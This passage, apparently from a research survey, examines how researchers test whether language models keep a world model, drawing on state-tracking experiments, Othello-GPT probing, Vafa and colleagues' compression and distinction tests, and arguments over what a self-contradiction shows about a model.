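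As a comparison, the researchers gave the untrained model a compiled ledger, a list of rules that a program had worked out from the actual changes. This shows what a perfect record can achieve without any training. The following results are for 300 conversations, some of them with kinds of rule that had not occurred in training:

| | Active rules obeyed | Withdrawn rules still followed |
|---|---|---|
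| Untrained model | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Compiled ledger, active rules only | 87.7% | 14.8% |
| Compiled ledger that also lists withdrawn rules as "do not follow" | 87.1% | 38.0% |
| After the first two training stages | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| After all three stages | 83.4% | 9.4% |

After two stages of training, the model wrote a perfect record 92% of the time on familiar kinds of rule, including withdrawn rules, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before training. This mismatch had been present since the first stage. The model had learned to obey rules in general, and nothing in its training examples had discouraged it from obeying withdrawn ones. The third stage corrected this with only 931 pairs and 17 minutes of training, while the accuracy of the written record hardly changed. A correct record therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it, a problem also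 seen with the narrators in NCP-Bench.

After all three stages, 37% of the conversations were free of mistakes, compared with 29% for the untrained model and 39% with the perfect ledger. The third stage also reduced relapses in a Qwen model and in a second training run with Llama, although in that run the final relapse rate was not clearly below the untrained model's. The training lowered the score on IFEval, a standard test of single instructions, from 72.5% to 66.0%. Varshney and Yadav tested only rules about format, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they expect that stronger models may rarely follow withdrawn rules in the first place.

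### When a written state adds errors

A written state replaces the history with one line, so a mistake in that line affects everything that depends on it. Nadgir and colleagues saw this when they pasted an equation from a different problem into the working. The model that wrote every equation tended to ignore the original problem and solve the other one. It also carried its own mistakes from one equation to the next, while models that wrote the equation less often were more likely to recover.

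How long an error lasts depends on the kind of update. If a ledger puts Mara's key in the wrong box, the next sentence that names the key's box corrects the entry. A later swap does not correct an earlier error. In one of Lee's tests, a model misread event 278 out of 43,687, and the program's record was wrong at every later point. Even very rare misreadings can therefore matter. A small Nemotron model misread only 2 of 5,000 swaps, which spoiled the results for two of its five documents.

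A program can mark doubtful entries instead of committing to them, but it may then leave out correct changes. In a test on customer conversations, Lee's system held back 1,288 changes as uncertain, of which 1,162 would have been right. The record also needs a place for whatever the text reports. Swaps fit easily into a table, but hints, changes of mind and unresolved points in free conversation are harder to record. On 150 questions about such conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra answered 94.7% correctly from the text alone and 86.0% with the external record.

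A contradiction rate can also miss errors in a shared record, because answers that a model reads from the same outdated record agree with each other.

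## What would count as a local world model

Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models partly because they test for different things. Some look only at a model's answers, while others look for a state inside the model that produces them. A third test would accept any model that works out the right state whenever a question requires it.

### Judging by the answers

In its weakest form, the behavioural view requires only that a model's answers all fit one possible world state. A contradiction check tests this, and a model with a stale state can pass it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a much stronger version, in which a state determines what can happen next. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, while histories that lead to different states must differ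 in at least one continuation they allow.

Take two boxes, a key and three short histories:

| History | Text | Where the key is |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mara puts the key in the red box. | red box |
| B | Mara puts the key in the blue box. Tom moves it to the red box. | red box |
| C | Mara puts the key in the red box. Tom moves it to the blue box. | blue box |

The *compression* test compares A with B, after which a model should accept the same next sentences. "Ana takes the key out of the red box" should be acceptable after both, and the same sentence about the blue box should be acceptable after neither. The *distinction* test compares A with C, and the model should accept the sentence about the red box only after A. A model that always uses the key's first location fails both tests, because it separates A from B and treats A and C alike. A model that accepts every sentence passes the compression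 test but fails the distinction test.

The continuations may have to be several words long. "Ana opens the red box" is possible after both A and C, and only "and takes out the key" distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

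Their main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on lists of directions, such as "north, east", for trips between two points. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a map with altered distances, and some from random walks. The compression column gives the share of route pairs that the model treated alike when it should have. The distinction column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that it got right. For the last column, the researchers replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one 10% of the time.

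| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, but detours on 1% of turns reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. It could evidently plan a trip but couldn't reliably recover from an unexpected turn.

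The random-walk model is harder to interpret because it failed half the compression tests, yet detours hardly affected it. The compression test is strict. It counts a turn as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%, so the model fails if it gives a turn 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after an equivalent one. But occasional errors don't fully explain the model's failures. The map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions, while a map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

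Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats, which are closer to entity tracking because the prompt describes the situation. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. The other seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 8% and 53%.

Ordinary stories are harder to test this way because two histories rarely lead to exactly the same state. "Tom moves the key back to the blue box" makes sense after B but not after A. A researcher would have to limit the test to continuations that depend only on the key's location.

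In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test. They train a model further on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state, then check whether its answers to new inputs also depend only on the state. For the key story, the task might be to output 1 whenever the key is in the red box. After this training, a model that relies on the state should give A and B the same output.

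They applied this to a transformer that predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from this failure and describes its cause as still unclear. However, a law of gravity is general knowledge, so failing to learn it is only indirect evidence about whether a model can represent one particular situation.

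### Judging by what is inside

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, argue that even perfect answers aren't enough. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of all possible move sequences, and they see little point in saying that it has a model of the game. They require instead that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read the state from the network's activations:

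g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the situation, α(w) is the text that describes it, f computes the activations, g is the probe, and φ(w) is the part of the situation that matters, such as the key's location. They add three conditions to rule out trivial cases:

- *Learned:* an equally simple function can't read the state directly from the input.
- *Emergent:* an equally simple function can't read it from the output, so the state is more than the answer that the task demands.
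- *Causal:* the state determines some aspect of the output, so changing it inside the network has a predictable effect.

Other researchers use "local world model" differently from PragWorld, to mean a world model that works only in a limited range of situations. Their example is the beaker probe, which is weak evidence for such a model because nearly all of its success came from beakers that required no tracking.

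The best evidence for this view comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change several squares, but a list of moves records only where each disc was placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but only 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well when the test included such games. A nonlinear probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% in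 an untrained network.

The researchers then altered the model's activations until the probe read one square differently. If the model used the board that the probe reads, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. They nearly did, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position. Without the alteration, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the same altered board. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game.

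Linear probes had failed in that study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that they reach up to 99.6% accuracy if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The model had recorded each disc relative to the player whose turn it was. Late in the game, though, it often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, so it probably has other ways of finding them. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions.

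Later studies mostly support the idea that the models have an internal board but disagree about how orderly it is. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that their activations matched closely. They consider this stronger evidence than probes, although similar activations don't show that any of the models uses a board. With the most training data, all seven almost always predicted a legal next move, but 3% to 6% of their predictions were wrong when they had to give two moves in a row. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the model updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure that separate probes miss, since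 squares and colours are distinct concepts. Other researchers have found what Vafa and colleagues call "bags of heuristics", many rules that each cover a small part of the board.

The two approaches can give different results for the same game. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, while a version trained on championship games did poorly on both. In 2025, they trained new models and taught them tasks that depended on the board. Training on Othello had made their transformer less likely to separate different boards, and its score fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When asked for the whole board, they often got discs wrong but still gave a board with the right set of legal moves, so they had recovered "enough of" the board for the original task.

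*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treat Othello-GPT as a clear case of an internal model. The case is convincing for Othello, but a small network trained only on Othello moves is a poor guide to how a chatbot reads a story. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mechanistic evidence for world models as "growing", and both studies it cites there are the ones that edited Othello boards.

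### Working out the state on demand

Tang and colleagues found that models collect the relevant parts of a text when asked a question, without keeping a record of what is in every box. This needn't count against the models, because the story remains in the context window and they can work out the key's location each time, much as a reader can look back at the page. If a model gets every answer right, its answers will also agree with each other.

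The "every answer" condition is hard to verify because shortcuts such as the remove tag can work well enough on one test to look like a general ability to assemble states. Tang and colleagues point out that keeping a record would also have a practical advantage, since the model could look up any box directly, however many operations came before.

On-demand assembly is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that a state be emergent. When a text ends with "Box 1 contains the", the model is about to output the contents of Box 1. A probe that finds those contents at that point may have found only the answer, not a model of the boxes. Finding the contents of a box that nobody had asked about would be better evidence, but the probes mostly failed to do this.

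### Four cases

Suppose Mara puts the key in the red box and Tom moves it to the blue box. Four models each answer several questions about the result:

- The *correct* model always places the key in the blue box.
- The *stale* model always places it in the red box and describes the blue box as empty.
- The *contradictory* model answers that the key is in the blue box and also that the red box contains it, although a probe finds the right location in its activations.
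- The *evasive* model answers only that the key is in one of the boxes.

The table assumes that each model behaves in the same way on other stories.

| Model | Answers fit one state | Passes compression and distinction | State readable and in use | Right state on demand | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | can't tell from answers | yes | zero |
| Stale | yes | no | current state not in use | no | zero |
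| Contradictory | no | no | readable, used only sometimes | for some questions | above zero |
| Evasive | yes | no | can't tell from answers | no evidence | zero |

A contradiction rate identifies the contradictory model but gives the other three the same perfect score. Checking answers for accuracy would identify the stale model, and counting definite answers would identify the evasive one. Neither check would show whether the correct model keeps a record or assembles each answer separately. The contradiction rate also can't distinguish the contradictory model from one that has no information about the key and guesses.

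Some definitions would credit even the stale model with a world model, one that represents the situation before Tom arrived. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025), for example, describes world models as trading correctness for consistency, since they predict exactly one outcome in each situation but that outcome may be wrong.

### What follows from a contradiction

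A contradiction shows either that a model has no single record of the situation or that it misread the record at least once. A researcher has to rule out a misreading before concluding that the record is missing.

*AI and World Models* (2026) takes the strictest position, that current language models are unreliable because they have no world model at all. The essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* lists self-contradiction among several symptoms of the same problem and argues that people's mistakes, by contrast, are usually coherent. A commenter objected that training may be to blame, because it rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. A model may also pick one wrong word by chance and then continue as if it were right. Either could produce a contradiction in a model that had the correct state. The essay's author replied that language models do contain models of the world,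 but as "a bunch of fragments", which is a much weaker claim than that they have none.

The objection relies on Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance and competence in human language, which Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt to machines in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. *Performance* is how well a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and *competence* is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers readily doubt that a language model's good performance shows competence, but rarely doubt that its bad performance shows a lack of competence.

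*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes the rule that a failure shows a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", in which case the mistake is closer to a perceptual error than a counting error.

Such explanations are sometimes right. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding tests of the same ability lowered scores, especially for smaller models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests measuring competence by the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and performance by its replies to prompts. Drożdż and Heilbron's results fit this suggestion, since instruction tuning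 improved only the models' stated answers.

Any mistake could be explained by saying that the model had the right information but failed to show it, so this explanation needs separate evidence. Guo and colleagues found such evidence for stale answers when they read the current value from inside the model and corrected most of the errors. However, many contradictions in the Yes-No Game came from faulty comparisons, and in the box task the model apparently had no full record to misread, so contradictions have several causes.

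A model's record may also be incomplete. The Othello models that recovered just enough of the board would answer some questions well and others badly. Similarly, a language model could track who has the key, because the next sentence often depends on it, but lose track of which boxes are empty.

A contradiction rate is more informative than a single contradiction. In the three-box test, a model that had a correct record but got each answer wrong 5% of the time would contradict itself in about 14% of sets, compared with 62.5% for a model that answered "yes" or "no" at random. One contradictory set therefore favours guessing by only about 4.5 to 1, but the two models would be easy to tell apart over 100 stories. A model that assembled each answer separately and was wrong 5% of the time would also contradict itself in about 14% of sets, so we can't tell from the rate whether a model had a record.

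People also make mistakes about stories, as Drożdż and Heilbron's participants did, but psychologists don't conclude that readers have no situation models. The evidence for situation models comes from other work, however, such as the memory experiment with the turtles. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* adds that people hold several world models, which are each internally consistent but may disagree with one another. The tidying stories can't show whether hurried readers contradict themselves less often than language models, because each story came with only one question.
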